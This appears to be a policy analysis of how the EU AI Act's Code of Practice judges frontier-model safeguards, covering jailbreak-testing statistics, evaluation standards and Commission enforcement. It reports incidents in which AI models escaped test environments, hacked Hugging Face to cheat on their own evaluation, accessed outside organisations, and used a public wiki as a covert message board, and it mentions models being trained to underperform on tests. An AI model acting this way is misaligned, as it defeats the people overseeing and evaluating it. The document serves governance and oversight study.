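Timm and colleagues measured how much skill matters by running 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones in five fields, from chemical weapons to cyberattacks. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one field.

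| Model | Random attacks that succeeded | Expert-guided attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expert guidance raised the success rate about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini, so a regulator couldn't correct random tests by multiplying every result by the same number. Random tests still ranked the weaknesses well, because the experts mostly succeeded against the same models and in the same fields. Even the expert figures may understate the danger, because the experts did not tailor their attacks to any one model and the study left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses.

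Random trials remain useful where nobody is adapting to the filter. For example, they can show whether an update has weakened the filter against known attacks, or how often it interferes with ordinary customers' requests.

### How much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard

OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. On that view, the right measure of a mitigation is how much it costs an attacker to get past it. Timm and colleagues estimate this cost, giving a minimum where they found no jailbreak. Their estimates differ more than a hundredfold between models. They assume that the attacker already has the team's testing tools, so an attacker without them would face a higher cost at first.

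The study also sets a minimum standard. A model fails if known or easily discovered attacks of the kinds tested can reliably make it give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues stress that passing doesn't make a model secure. Failing shows that the provider has not adopted defences that other developers have described publicly and already use. Such defences are close to the Code's idea of best practice, so a signatory whose model failed would struggle to argue that its mitigations were appropriate.

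The effort testers spend doesn't measure the effort an attacker needs. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one powerful chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It reported about 200,000 for Astra, but this doesn't mean the testing was weaker, because that figure covers only one part of the search and the search methods had also become more efficient. Another of OpenAI's tests is closer to what a regulator needs. It gives an automated attacker a limited number of attempts and counts the model as safe only if it withstands all of them.

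OpenAI also hired four private firms to attack Astra's safeguards and gave them more feedback than customers get. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The statistics of clean trials apply to teams as well as to requests. If four independent teams all fail, the next team of similar skill could still have up to a 53 per cent chance of succeeding, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would require 59 teams to fail. No provider is likely to hire so many, so the strength of the evidence depends on the teams' skill, time and access. OpenAI's own searches, which used the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, found further jailbreaks that gave help with cyberattacks. The company says it introduced mitigations for them.

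### Coverage and speed

A safeguard may be very strong in one area and absent in another, so an overall score isn't enough. Testers can measure coverage by listing every harmful task in the provider's risk scenarios and testing the safeguard on each one. In tests of xAI's models, expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields the number was similar or higher on Grok 4.5.

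Coverage is measured against the provider's list of scenarios, which may be incomplete. If the list includes power stations but not the substations that distribute the electricity, Larch can pass every test and still help someone cause a blackout. A high percentage can also mislead, since a filter that covers nine out of ten tasks is of little use if attackers can do those nine themselves and need Larch only for the tenth.

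When a safeguard fails, the harm can depend on how quickly the provider responds. Suppose an attacker needs 40 hours of work with Larch to prepare a blackout. The provider may prevent it by noticing and closing the account after five hours, but after 60 hours the attacker will already have finished preparing. A quick response helps less when a single answer is enough to cause the damage, because the provider can't take the answer back. OpenAI is less concerned about any single biological answer getting through, because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated help tailored to each step.

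This measure is weak because a provider can only time the attacks it notices. An average of five hours may leave out a dozen attacks that nobody found. Unannounced tests by outsiders would fix this, because the testers know when each attack began. The Code's reporting deadlines don't fix it, because they also depend on what the provider notices. A provider must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware that its model was involved.

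### Two proposals from GovAI

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June 2026, argues that no agreed way exists to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies. It makes seven recommendations, based on four principles:

- **Comparability:** companies would use shared tests and report results for each type of biological risk, together with wrongful refusals. They would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
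- **Deployment:** companies would report on each major way they offer a model, instead of once per model.
- **Change over time:** companies would specify how safeguards get stronger as a model becomes more helpful to attackers within the same capability tier, and how they respond to new findings.
- **Scientific use:** vetted researchers would get access to more of a model's abilities, with extra oversight where the safeguards are looser.

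Astra shows why separate reports are necessary. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that involved writing a program to prove that a software flaw is exploitable, but 92 per cent with the settings for vetted defenders. A single figure for Astra's safeguards would not describe either group of users. The recommendation about change within a tier would also help with a series of small upgrades like Larch's ten successors.

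GovAI's October report on biological risks under the AI Act makes nine recommendations, this time addressed to the Code's requirements. Its five priority areas are:

- testing the risks of special access for trusted users;
- monitoring models after release, with procedures for escalating problems and reporting incidents;
- reporting how well safeguards work and how robust they are;
- linking each capability threshold to a named response;
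- reporting uplift in a standard format.

The report describes how providers can meet the Code's general requirements, but some of its recommendations need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. The Office can draw on outside experts. According to SecureBio (2026), a consortium led by FAR.AI that includes SecureBio and GovAI will monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for the Office. SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models, so the Office would need to know about such ties when relying on the consortium's judgement of a provider.

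GovAI's June report acknowledges that most current tests examine the model and neglect other safeguards, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches how to combine test results for all safeguards into "safeguard levels", which would help evaluators judge whether a deployment is adequately protected against different attackers. The AI Office would still have to decide which attackers each kind of deployment must withstand. The Code's drafters made that decision for theft when they settled on a team of ten professionals with €1 million.

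## How can a code set a standard while evaluation methods are still changing?

The Code's description of a thief should stay useful for years, because ten professionals with €1 million will still be a recognisable threat in 2028. A required test score would become outdated sooner. Suppose the Code had stated in July 2025 that a model is too weak to attack a power grid if it scores below 40 per cent on a named hacking test. If later models all scored 95 per cent, the test would no longer separate the dangerous ones from the rest. A provider could also train its model to fail those tasks, bringing its score below 40 per cent without reducing its hacking skills.

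An open term such as "appropriate" testing avoids both problems, but then Larch's provider can't be sure before release that its tests are good enough, and the AI Office can't easily prove afterwards that they weren't. The drafters tried several solutions between November 2024 and July 2025 and published reasons for many of their changes.

### Four wordings of one rule

In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the drafters required "best-in-class evaluations" without defining them. They asked readers what might determine whether a method suits a particular model and risk, and "whether an evaluation was thorough enough". The later versions answered differently:

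| Version | Tests required | How to tell whether a test qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "best-in-class evaluations" | Left open |
| December 2024 | "state-of-the-art model evaluations" | Most AI safety researchers would accept the method as among the best |
| March 2025 | "state-of-the-art model evaluations" | Industry consensus or AI Office guidance |
| July 2025 | "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" | The method is at the forefront of research, governance and technology |

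A survey could have settled a dispute under the December definition in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its organisers would first have had to decide who counts as an AI safety researcher, and many people who might qualify work for providers. The March definition in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) relied partly on the companies the rule was meant to bind.

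Both drafts also let the AI Office list methods that were not good enough. The final definition mentions no such list, but Recital 9 requires signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance. So the Office could probably still publish such a list without amending the Code.

### The indicators that disappeared

The second draft also had key performance indicators, most of them with numerical targets. The drafters called them preliminary and asked for comments. For the Model Report and the tests behind it, they included these:

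- 80 per cent of the tests for the highest risk tier are state of the art, and 50 per cent of those for lower tiers;
- 75 per cent of all tests have high internal and external validity;
- somebody has reproduced half of the tests for the highest tier;
- engineers spend at least 75 per cent as many hours on elicitation for the highest tiers as on the company's largest project outside safety.

Providers can easily meet such targets without improving their evaluations. Suppose Larch's provider runs ten tests for its highest tier, and six of them (60 per cent) are state of the art. If it leaves three of the older tests out of the Model Report, the share rises to six out of seven, or 86 per cent. It now meets the target with the same tests, and the AI Office knows less. The target for hours has a similar weakness. If elicitation takes 4,000 hours and the largest other project takes 10,000, the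 ratio is 40 per cent, but the provider can raise it to 80 per cent by splitting that project into two equal ones.

The drafters removed the indicators in March 2025. In notes on several measures in the third draft, they described the indicators as "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a provider could meet the wording of a target while defeating its purpose. They added that counting engineering hours did not suit the size and structure of many providers and "would not be sufficient either".

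In place of the indicators, they "sharpened the reporting Commitments". Under Measure 7.3 of the final text, published by the European Commission, a signatory must report all test results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how it ran and scored the tests. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A reader at the AI Office can look at five of Larch's attempts to break into a network and see whether it failed for lack of skill or because the testing software crashed, which they couldn't tell from a percentage score.

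Five samples are still very few. If Larch succeeds in one attempt out of 50, all five samples will show failures about 90 per cent of the time. The Office can ask for more samples, but they would take people longer to read.

One indicator from the second draft became an ordinary rule. The draft set a target that the Model Report compare the risk with and without mitigations for 100 per cent of identified systemic risks, and Measure 7.3 now requires that comparison. The objection about gaming is strong against percentages that stand in for quality, but much weaker against a precise duty to do a particular thing every time.

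The drafters also dropped some quantitative requirements for reasons other than gaming. They removed a requirement to define risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" because it conflicted with the freedom to define tiers in different ways. The third draft still asked providers to use their best efforts to state the main risks through quantitative indicators that track how close a model is to a risk tier. Under the final rule on estimating risk, providers have no such duty and can use words alone. Some of the resulting vagueness therefore came from the drafters' choice to allow flexibility.

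### What industry and civil society said

The trade body techUK (2025) called the removal of the indicators a major change, and LexisNexis (2025) described a shift from prescriptive rules to "results-focused expectations". Some in industry wanted even more flexibility. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, still found many provisions "overly complex, inflexible" or beyond what the Act requires. It argued that outside assessment should be optional because "evaluation science and standards are nascent", and that qualifications for testers should stay optional until verifiable standards exist.

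The immaturity of evaluation science does not fully support the paper's conclusion. If nobody can yet be sure that an outside evaluator's test is valid, the same is true of the provider's own test, which makes a second opinion more useful. The final Code keeps the duty to use outside evaluators, with two exceptions, but treats a PhD as only one example of suitable expertise.

The paper was more persuasive about timing. The third draft required an assessment of each planned model four weeks after the provider notified the Commission of it, which would often be before training had finished. The paper warned that this would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture". The final Code does not require this assessment.

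The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group, objected to the third draft over transparency and fundamental rights, not the indicators, and said it moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Hugging Face called regular updates to the code essential because they would let companies concentrate on present risks instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead.

Because the code is voluntary, the drafters also needed providers to sign it. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that several large providers had said they would not sign the previous version. The drafters never gave this as a reason for removing the indicators, but they couldn't ignore it.

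### Rules that can move with the science

Because the Code refers to the state of the art, its standard changes as evaluation methods improve, and nobody has to amend the text. If a university publishes a much better test of hacking skills in March, a provider that releases a model in September can't simply repeat last year's test. This gives providers less certainty, because a new method may appear when they are halfway through testing, and the Code does not specify how long they have to adopt it.

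The moving standard can also discourage openness, because a provider that publishes a better test raises the standard it has to meet itself. Some providers may accept this because their rivals have to meet the higher standard too. The second draft addressed the problem by setting a target for larger providers to share three new testing tools, each with at least five other providers or evaluators. In the final text, signatories only recognise the advantages of sharing.

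A code can also state an objective, list measures that achieve it, and let the provider substitute equally good ones. The Code does this for security. Recital 6 extends the idea to safety, where a provider's method merits "consideration for wider adoption" if the provider can demonstrate that it achieves equal or better outcomes more efficiently. The drafters had explained in the second draft that a fixed set of mitigations could become outdated "or worse, actively counterproductive".

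It is difficult to show that the substitute is equally good. An engineer can compare two encryption methods with some confidence, but comparing two filters against biological misuse is much harder. Substitution therefore works best in security, where methods are mature, and worst for dangerous capabilities, where a provider is most likely to want a new method. The AI Office faces the same problem with companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta. GovAI explains that the Commission draws on the Code when it assesses their alternative approaches.

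Where evidence is missing altogether, the precautionary principle in Recital 7 applies. The only specific consequence the recital states is that providers should consider where current trends in adoption and research are leading when they identify risks. Larch's provider should therefore consider what the model could do once thousands of companies have connected it to their systems. The recital does not specify how strong the evidence of safety must be before release.

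The code's third draft cited Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which sets out the precautionary principle for environmental policy. The final text omits the citation, but this probably changes little. Precaution also needs a limit, because almost any untested ability could be dangerous. EU courts have held that authorities can't base precautionary measures on a purely hypothetical risk, so the AI Office would need at least some scientific grounds for invoking the principle.

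The duty to justify may be a code's most useful tool while evaluation methods are changing. Measure 7.2 requires the provider to justify its decision in detail, so the AI Office doesn't have to know the best possible test. It can look for gaps in the argument, such as a test run without the tools that Larch's customers use. But a long justification can still be wrong, and the company that selects the evidence also wants to sell the model.

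Anthropic's voluntary policy counts a model's benefits in its favour, and the second draft of the code encouraged signatories to consider benefits when they explained a release. Measure 7.2 no longer includes that encouragement, which makes it harder for a signatory to argue that a benefit can excuse a risk.

### An inconclusive test under two default rules

Sooner or later a test will be inconclusive, and the outcome will then depend on what happens by default. In the earlier example, even after testing showed no sign that Larch could attack a power grid without human help, there was still a 23 per cent chance that it could.

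Of 100 models in this position, about 23 would be able to attack a grid. If the rule is to release unless danger is shown, all 100 would go on sale, including those 23. None would go on sale under a rule that withholds models unless safety is shown, and the public would lose the benefits of the other 77 or so.

Which error is worse depends on how much loss each causes. Suppose that keeping a harmless model off the market causes a loss of 1 unit, and that releasing a dangerous one without further safeguards causes a loss of 10. Suppose also that stronger safeguards would prevent 90 per cent of the harm and sacrifice 10 per cent of the benefits.

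| Rule | Harm from dangerous models | Benefits lost from harmless models | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless danger is shown | 230 | 0 | 230 |
| Withhold unless safety is shown | 0 | 77 | 77 |
| Release with stronger safeguards | 23 | 7.7 | About 31 |

The third option is the cheapest here, provided the safeguards prevent at least about 70 per cent of the harm. Otherwise, withholding the models would be better.

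The right default can change as tests improve. If the testers' methods would detect the ability 95 per cent of the time, only about 5 in 100 models with a clean result would have it. Releasing all 100 without stronger safeguards would then cause a loss of about 48 units, compared with about 95 from withholding them.

The default also affects how hard providers work to improve their tests. If they may release a model unless somebody shows it is dangerous, they benefit from weak tests, which seldom find danger. Requiring them to show that the model is safe gives them a reason to pay for better tests. But if no existing test can show safety, this stricter rule bans even harmless models.

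In August 2026, OpenAI treated its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities before confirming that it had them. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it could have released the model that month with safeguards meant for a less capable one.

Anthropic took a similar precaution over biological weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude 4 Opus with stronger safeguards. That decision is harder to judge. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is some evidence that the precaution was unnecessary for beginners. But the trial did not rule out a moderate benefit and did not cover trained biologists, so Anthropic's decision was still reasonable given what it knew.

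The Code leans towards withholding a model, because a signatory may proceed only after finding the risks acceptable, and a less advanced test is enough only if it "conclusively" rules out the risk. The third draft illustrated this last condition with a simple test that shows "without reasonable doubt" that a model lacks the necessary abilities. The final recital gives no example, which leaves signatories more room to decide what is conclusive.

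According to Martino Lena, that decision and the decision about when to stop testing are among the choices that shape a model's safety, but nobody requires providers to disclose them as choices. The AI Office could ask each signatory to state in its Model Report what result would have led it to keep testing. For Larch, that result might be any success on the last three steps of an attack. The Office could then see whether the provider stopped because the evidence was strong or because the release date had arrived.

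### Reopening a judgement when methods improve

A judgement that was sound at release can become unsound even if the model doesn't change. Measure 7.6 therefore requires a provider to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. Examples include developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods" or make earlier tests less informative about real use.

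Suppose researchers publish a new elicitation method that raises the scores of models similar to Larch by 20 points. Larch's provider must then redo the parts of the assessment that are no longer appropriate and update its report within a "reasonable" time. It must send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. If the new result puts Larch in tier 3, the provider has to add safeguards or restrict the model.

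Evaluation methods can also become less effective. Testers often look for signs of deception in a model's written reasoning, which works less well if that reasoning gets harder to follow. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about claims that new models are technically harder to monitor. Measure 7.5 already gives less legible reasoning as an example of what a Model Report should disclose.

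The words "materially" and "reasonable" make Measure 7.6 harder to enforce than a fixed schedule would be. The second draft had such a schedule, which would have required providers to repeat all tests for the highest risk tier every six months. The drafters dropped it in March 2025 to avoid unnecessary work.

The final Code keeps six-monthly reports but waives them if the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have stayed the same since the last report, even if testing has improved. If Larch stays the same for a year while testing improves greatly, the six-month deadline may never apply, leaving only the less definite duty to respond to material improvements in testing. The Commission could fix this by limiting the exception to cases in which the relevant tests have not materially improved either.

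### Revising the Code

Some problems can be fixed only by revising the code itself. An appendix to the third draft recommended a full review every two years, continuous guidance from the AI Office, and emergency updates to prevent an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm. The final code does not include the appendix, but the chairs and vice-chairs repeated the proposal in their statement of July 2025. They wanted regular reviews, "such as every 2 years", so that providers could predict when the rules might change. They said a review need not be as thorough as the original nine-month drafting process, and emergency updates should be very rare.

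On that timetable the first review would be due around July 2027. Two years is a long time to leave a list of tests unchanged, but it is reasonable for definitions and procedures, which providers need time to implement. According to the third draft, an update applies only to signatories that sign it, so a company that dislikes a stricter Code can decline, which it could not do with ordinary legislation. An emergency update would achieve little if the main providers refused to sign it.

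The July 2025 text of the code was still in use in late 2026. Uuk's summary of the AI Board's meeting on 18 November mentions neither a revision nor a standard for models with systemic risk. The Commission's recent work has focused on interpretation. Its October 2026 report on Commitment 8 covers who is responsible for risk inside a company, and other projects concern outside evaluators. This work helps organise testing, but it doesn't settle which tests are good enough. It is also unclear whether Recital 9 requires signatories to follow the October report, because the Commission's catalogue lists it as a report and not as AI Office guidance.

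Guidance on tests would require somebody to follow the research continuously. In 2025 the chairs complained that this was "nobody's job" at the AI Office and called for a foresight unit. The Office now does at least some of this work. In November 2026 it presented the Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, with a survey of technological developments that covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

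### What a harmonised standard could fix

The drafters expected the Code to be a "bridge until the adoption of a harmonised standard". Such a standard would give providers the presumption of conformity that the Code can't offer, and therefore much of the certainty they say they lack. Until one exists, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects, under Recital 4.

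A standard that prescribed particular tests would bring back the original problem, because models might outgrow a hacking test before a committee had agreed on it, and a provider that passed could still claim the presumption. The committee could instead standardise things that change more slowly, such as how to report a result, calculate its uncertainty or describe an attacker, and how soon to repeat an assessment when a better method appears. Experts who disagree about the best test for Larch could still agree that its provider must state how many attempts the model had.

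## Who decides whether a provider's work is adequate?

The provider decides first. No EU official has to approve a model before it goes on sale, so Larch's provider can release it as soon as it concludes that the risks are acceptable. The Commission can disagree afterwards, demand changes and impose fines. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase those fines, so it will make the final decision on what "appropriate" and "adequate" mean.

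### The provider's reasons

A signatory justifies its decision in the Model Report and states the conditions under which that justification would fail. Measure 7.2 of the Code, as published by the European Commission, also requires the signatory to explain how it reached the decision, including whether outside evaluators or anyone else influenced it.

Larch's provider might write that the risk is acceptable because its filter stops attackers from using the model against power-station software. It might add that this justification would fail if anyone got past the filter for more than a day, or if customers connected Larch to tools that the testers had not used. The AI Office could check both conditions, but it would find a vaguer condition, such as a substantial rise in risk, much harder to check.

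The provider has a reason to keep its listed conditions vague. If one of them is met, it normally has to reassess the model and update the report, and a precise condition makes it clear when that duty applies. The Office should send back a report whose conditions nobody could observe.

The Office also gets some evidence that the provider did not write. The provider must attach any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows, but does not have to endorse them. If an evaluator had found the filter weak before Larch's release, the Office could read both the evaluator's assessment and the provider's, and ask the provider why it released the model.

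The timing favours the provider. The full report is due by the day of release, but it can arrive up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith. The provider must then send an interim report without delay, with the justification and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but the test results can follow. Larch could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the Office sees the evidence behind the justification.

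### What the Commission can do if it disagrees

The Commission's main powers are in four articles of the AI Act, which Cornelißen (2026) summarises in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The right-hand column applies them to Larch.

| Article | Power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Ask for the records of the 200 hours of attacks on the filter |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, directly or through appointed experts | Send its own testers to attack the filter |
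| 93 | Request compliance or mitigations, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Require identity checks, or take Larch off the EU market |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to €300 million if turnover is €10 billion |

Cornelißen points out that the Commission can also fine a provider for a false, incomplete or misleading answer, or for refusing access to a model. These cases are the easiest to prove, because the Commission doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous.

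In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The European Union's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* (2024) allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two purposes, but it must consult the AI Board first. It can check compliance only if the documents are insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

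The rules for such evaluations give the Commission more access than most outside testers get. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for access to a model's parameters, its source code and the computers that run it, up to the full access that employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests. When it appoints experts, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider may object to the choice.

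Article 93 comes closest to defining when the Commission can overrule a provider. The Commission may request mitigations where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" at EU level, and a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. "Substantiated" is a standard of evidence, and the Commission could meet it by getting past Larch's filter in three days and recording how. "Serious" depends on how much risk is too much, and the Act gives no figure for that.

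The provider may then offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. In that case, the two would negotiate what counts as adequate. This could produce a better safeguard than an order, since the provider knows its model best. But a settlement with one company does not bind its competitors, who would learn little from it unless the Commission published the terms.

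If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, based on a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the law. To impose a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply, and show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

That last condition matters when the law states no limit on risk. Suppose the Commission tried to fine Larch's provider for accepting a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a blackout, arguing that such a lax limit can't be state of the art. The provider would reply that nobody had published a stricter limit, so it could not have known it was in breach. The first decisions will probably concern skipped tests or misleading reports, which would avoid that argument.

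### Providers that have not signed

Meta refused to sign the Code but has the same legal duties as the companies that did. Under Article 55(2), it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission", so the Commission, rather than the provider, judges whether the alternative is adequate.

The Act gives no test for that judgement. In its July 2025 guidelines for providers, the Commission suggests that a non-signatory could compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. For signatories, it says enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code.

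A gap analysis makes the Code the standard even for companies that rejected it. This is convenient for the Commission, but it works better for some measures than for others. If a non-signatory reports incidents within four days instead of the Code's five, the comparison is easy. If it has no filter but pays a large team to monitor how customers use the model, someone has to judge whether the team stops as many attacks as a filter would. The Commission would need test results for both, and companies might not have tested the two methods in the same way.

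Unlike a signatory, a non-signatory can argue that the Code requires more than Article 55 does, so falling short of the Code is not a breach of the law. The Commission denies that the Code adds any obligations. If it fined a non-signatory such as Meta for falling short of the Code's level, the Court of Justice would have to decide what Article 55 itself requires. The answer would matter to signatories too, because the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

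### Enforcement since August 2026

The new powers took effect days after two serious failures. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet so they could cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests.

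On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission did not name them. Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* reports that the Commission left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

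OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found the documents inadequate and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

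Uuk reports that in November the Commission also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. The answers should help the Commission find out what went wrong. Going by its spokesperson's description of the questions, the Commission did not ask the companies to defend how much risk they accept.

The Commission has not yet made a finding. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

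Any investigation will face a dispute over whether the Act applies to these incidents, in which models escaped from tests. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) cites lawyers who say this exclusion covers the incidents, and sources close to the Commission who say the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

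Each side has a good textual argument. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and those words would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. But the exemption is explicit, and the Code can't remove it, even though signatories recognise a duty to manage risk during development. The answer may depend on whether the models that escaped were already on sale, because it is hard to describe a test of such a model as taking place before it reached the market.

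### The people who would do the judging

In late July, Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Three days later, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies. An earlier Agence Europe report by Pisonero Hernández said 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. These figures may count different or overlapping groups, so they can't simply be added together. Each is well below the 100 people that the chairs who drafted the chapter wanted for the safety unit alone.

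Suppose ten providers each release four major models a year, and 36 people work only on examining the 40 Model Reports. Each report would get nearly 11 months of one person's time, which is enough to read it closely and rerun some of the tests but not to repeat something like the biology trial with 153 participants. In practice, the same staff also have to deal with incidents and with answers from more than 30 companies.

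Outside help partly makes up for this. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped human control. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing them.

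Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups argue that staff and access should be used for verification. Because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, the groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. This is a sensible priority. A regulator that can rerun a provider's most important test doesn't need to rerun all of them, because the provider can't know in advance which one it will choose.

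### What outsiders can see

The public knows that the Commission sent requests, when it sent them and roughly what they covered, but not the questions, the answers or most of the recipients. The full Model Reports are not public either. Once the Commission opens proceedings, it must protect business secrets in its files, and only the company under investigation has a right to see those files.

Some secrecy keeps useful details from attackers, but it also hides facts that would not help them. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission said two days later that it had received an incident report, but its spokesman would not give the date it arrived, Cornelißen reports. Without that date, nobody outside the Commission can tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay.

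The same spokesman said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. He did not say what would make a case extreme, so providers do not know what would lead to the most severe penalty.

### How the Commission has judged online platforms

The Commission already has experience judging risk assessments under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which, like the AI Act, does not state how much risk may remain. The DSA requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year and then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them.

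Temu, an online marketplace, submitted a risk assessment in October 2024. The Commission opened an investigation that month and announced preliminary findings on 28 July 2025. Its mystery shoppers found that customers were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, including baby toys and small electronics. The Commission described Temu's assessment as inaccurate because Temu had relied on general industry information instead of details of its own marketplace. The Commission said this might have led to inadequate measures against illegal products.

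The Commission identified a fault in the evidence and supported its case with a test of its own, without having to decide how many dangerous toys are acceptable. It could criticise Larch's provider in the same way if the provider estimated the risk of a blackout from published studies of other models and never tested Larch.

The case against TikTok also concerned the quality of its mitigations. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback could harm its users. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how much time children spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considered the safeguards too weak, because users could easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and the parental controls required time and skill from parents.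 TikTok rejected the findings.

The Commission suggested that TikTok would have to change the basic design of its service, for instance by switching off endless scrolling over time. If the Commission took the same approach to AI, a provider couldn't defend a dangerous ability by arguing that general ability is the essence of its business. The British guidance might allow that defence.

In both cases the company could respond before any final decision. Preliminary findings took nine months for Temu and two years for TikTok. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. It did not concern a risk assessment. The rules X broke are specific, and it is easier to prove that an archive lacks information than that an assessment lacks depth. One fine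 is little evidence, but it fits the expectation that clear rules produce decisions sooner.

Two years is long enough for an AI provider to replace Larch several times. The evidence is also harder to collect. Mystery shoppers can buy a hundred toys and count the illegal ones, but nobody can sample blackouts that way. The nearest equivalent is to attack the safeguards, which the Commission can do as often as it likes once it has access.

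### Audits without agreed criteria

Unlike the Code, the DSA requires each large platform to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must rate compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative. The first audit reports came out in late 2024.

Auditors normally compare a company's conduct with a standard written by someone else. The DSA's terms were too open to provide such a standard, and the Commission's audit rules require platforms to give auditors the benchmarks the platforms use to monitor their own compliance. In the first round of audits, auditors often used the platforms' own definitions. Some gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was already investigating, though these were often the duties on which an independent opinion would have been most useful.

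In a hypothetical case, the law requires two platforms to act on complaints in a "timely" manner. One defines this as within seven days and meets that deadline 99 per cent of the time, while the other defines it as within 24 hours and meets that deadline 80 per cent of the time. An auditor who uses each company's own definition might pass the first and fail the second, although the second deals with most complaints much faster.

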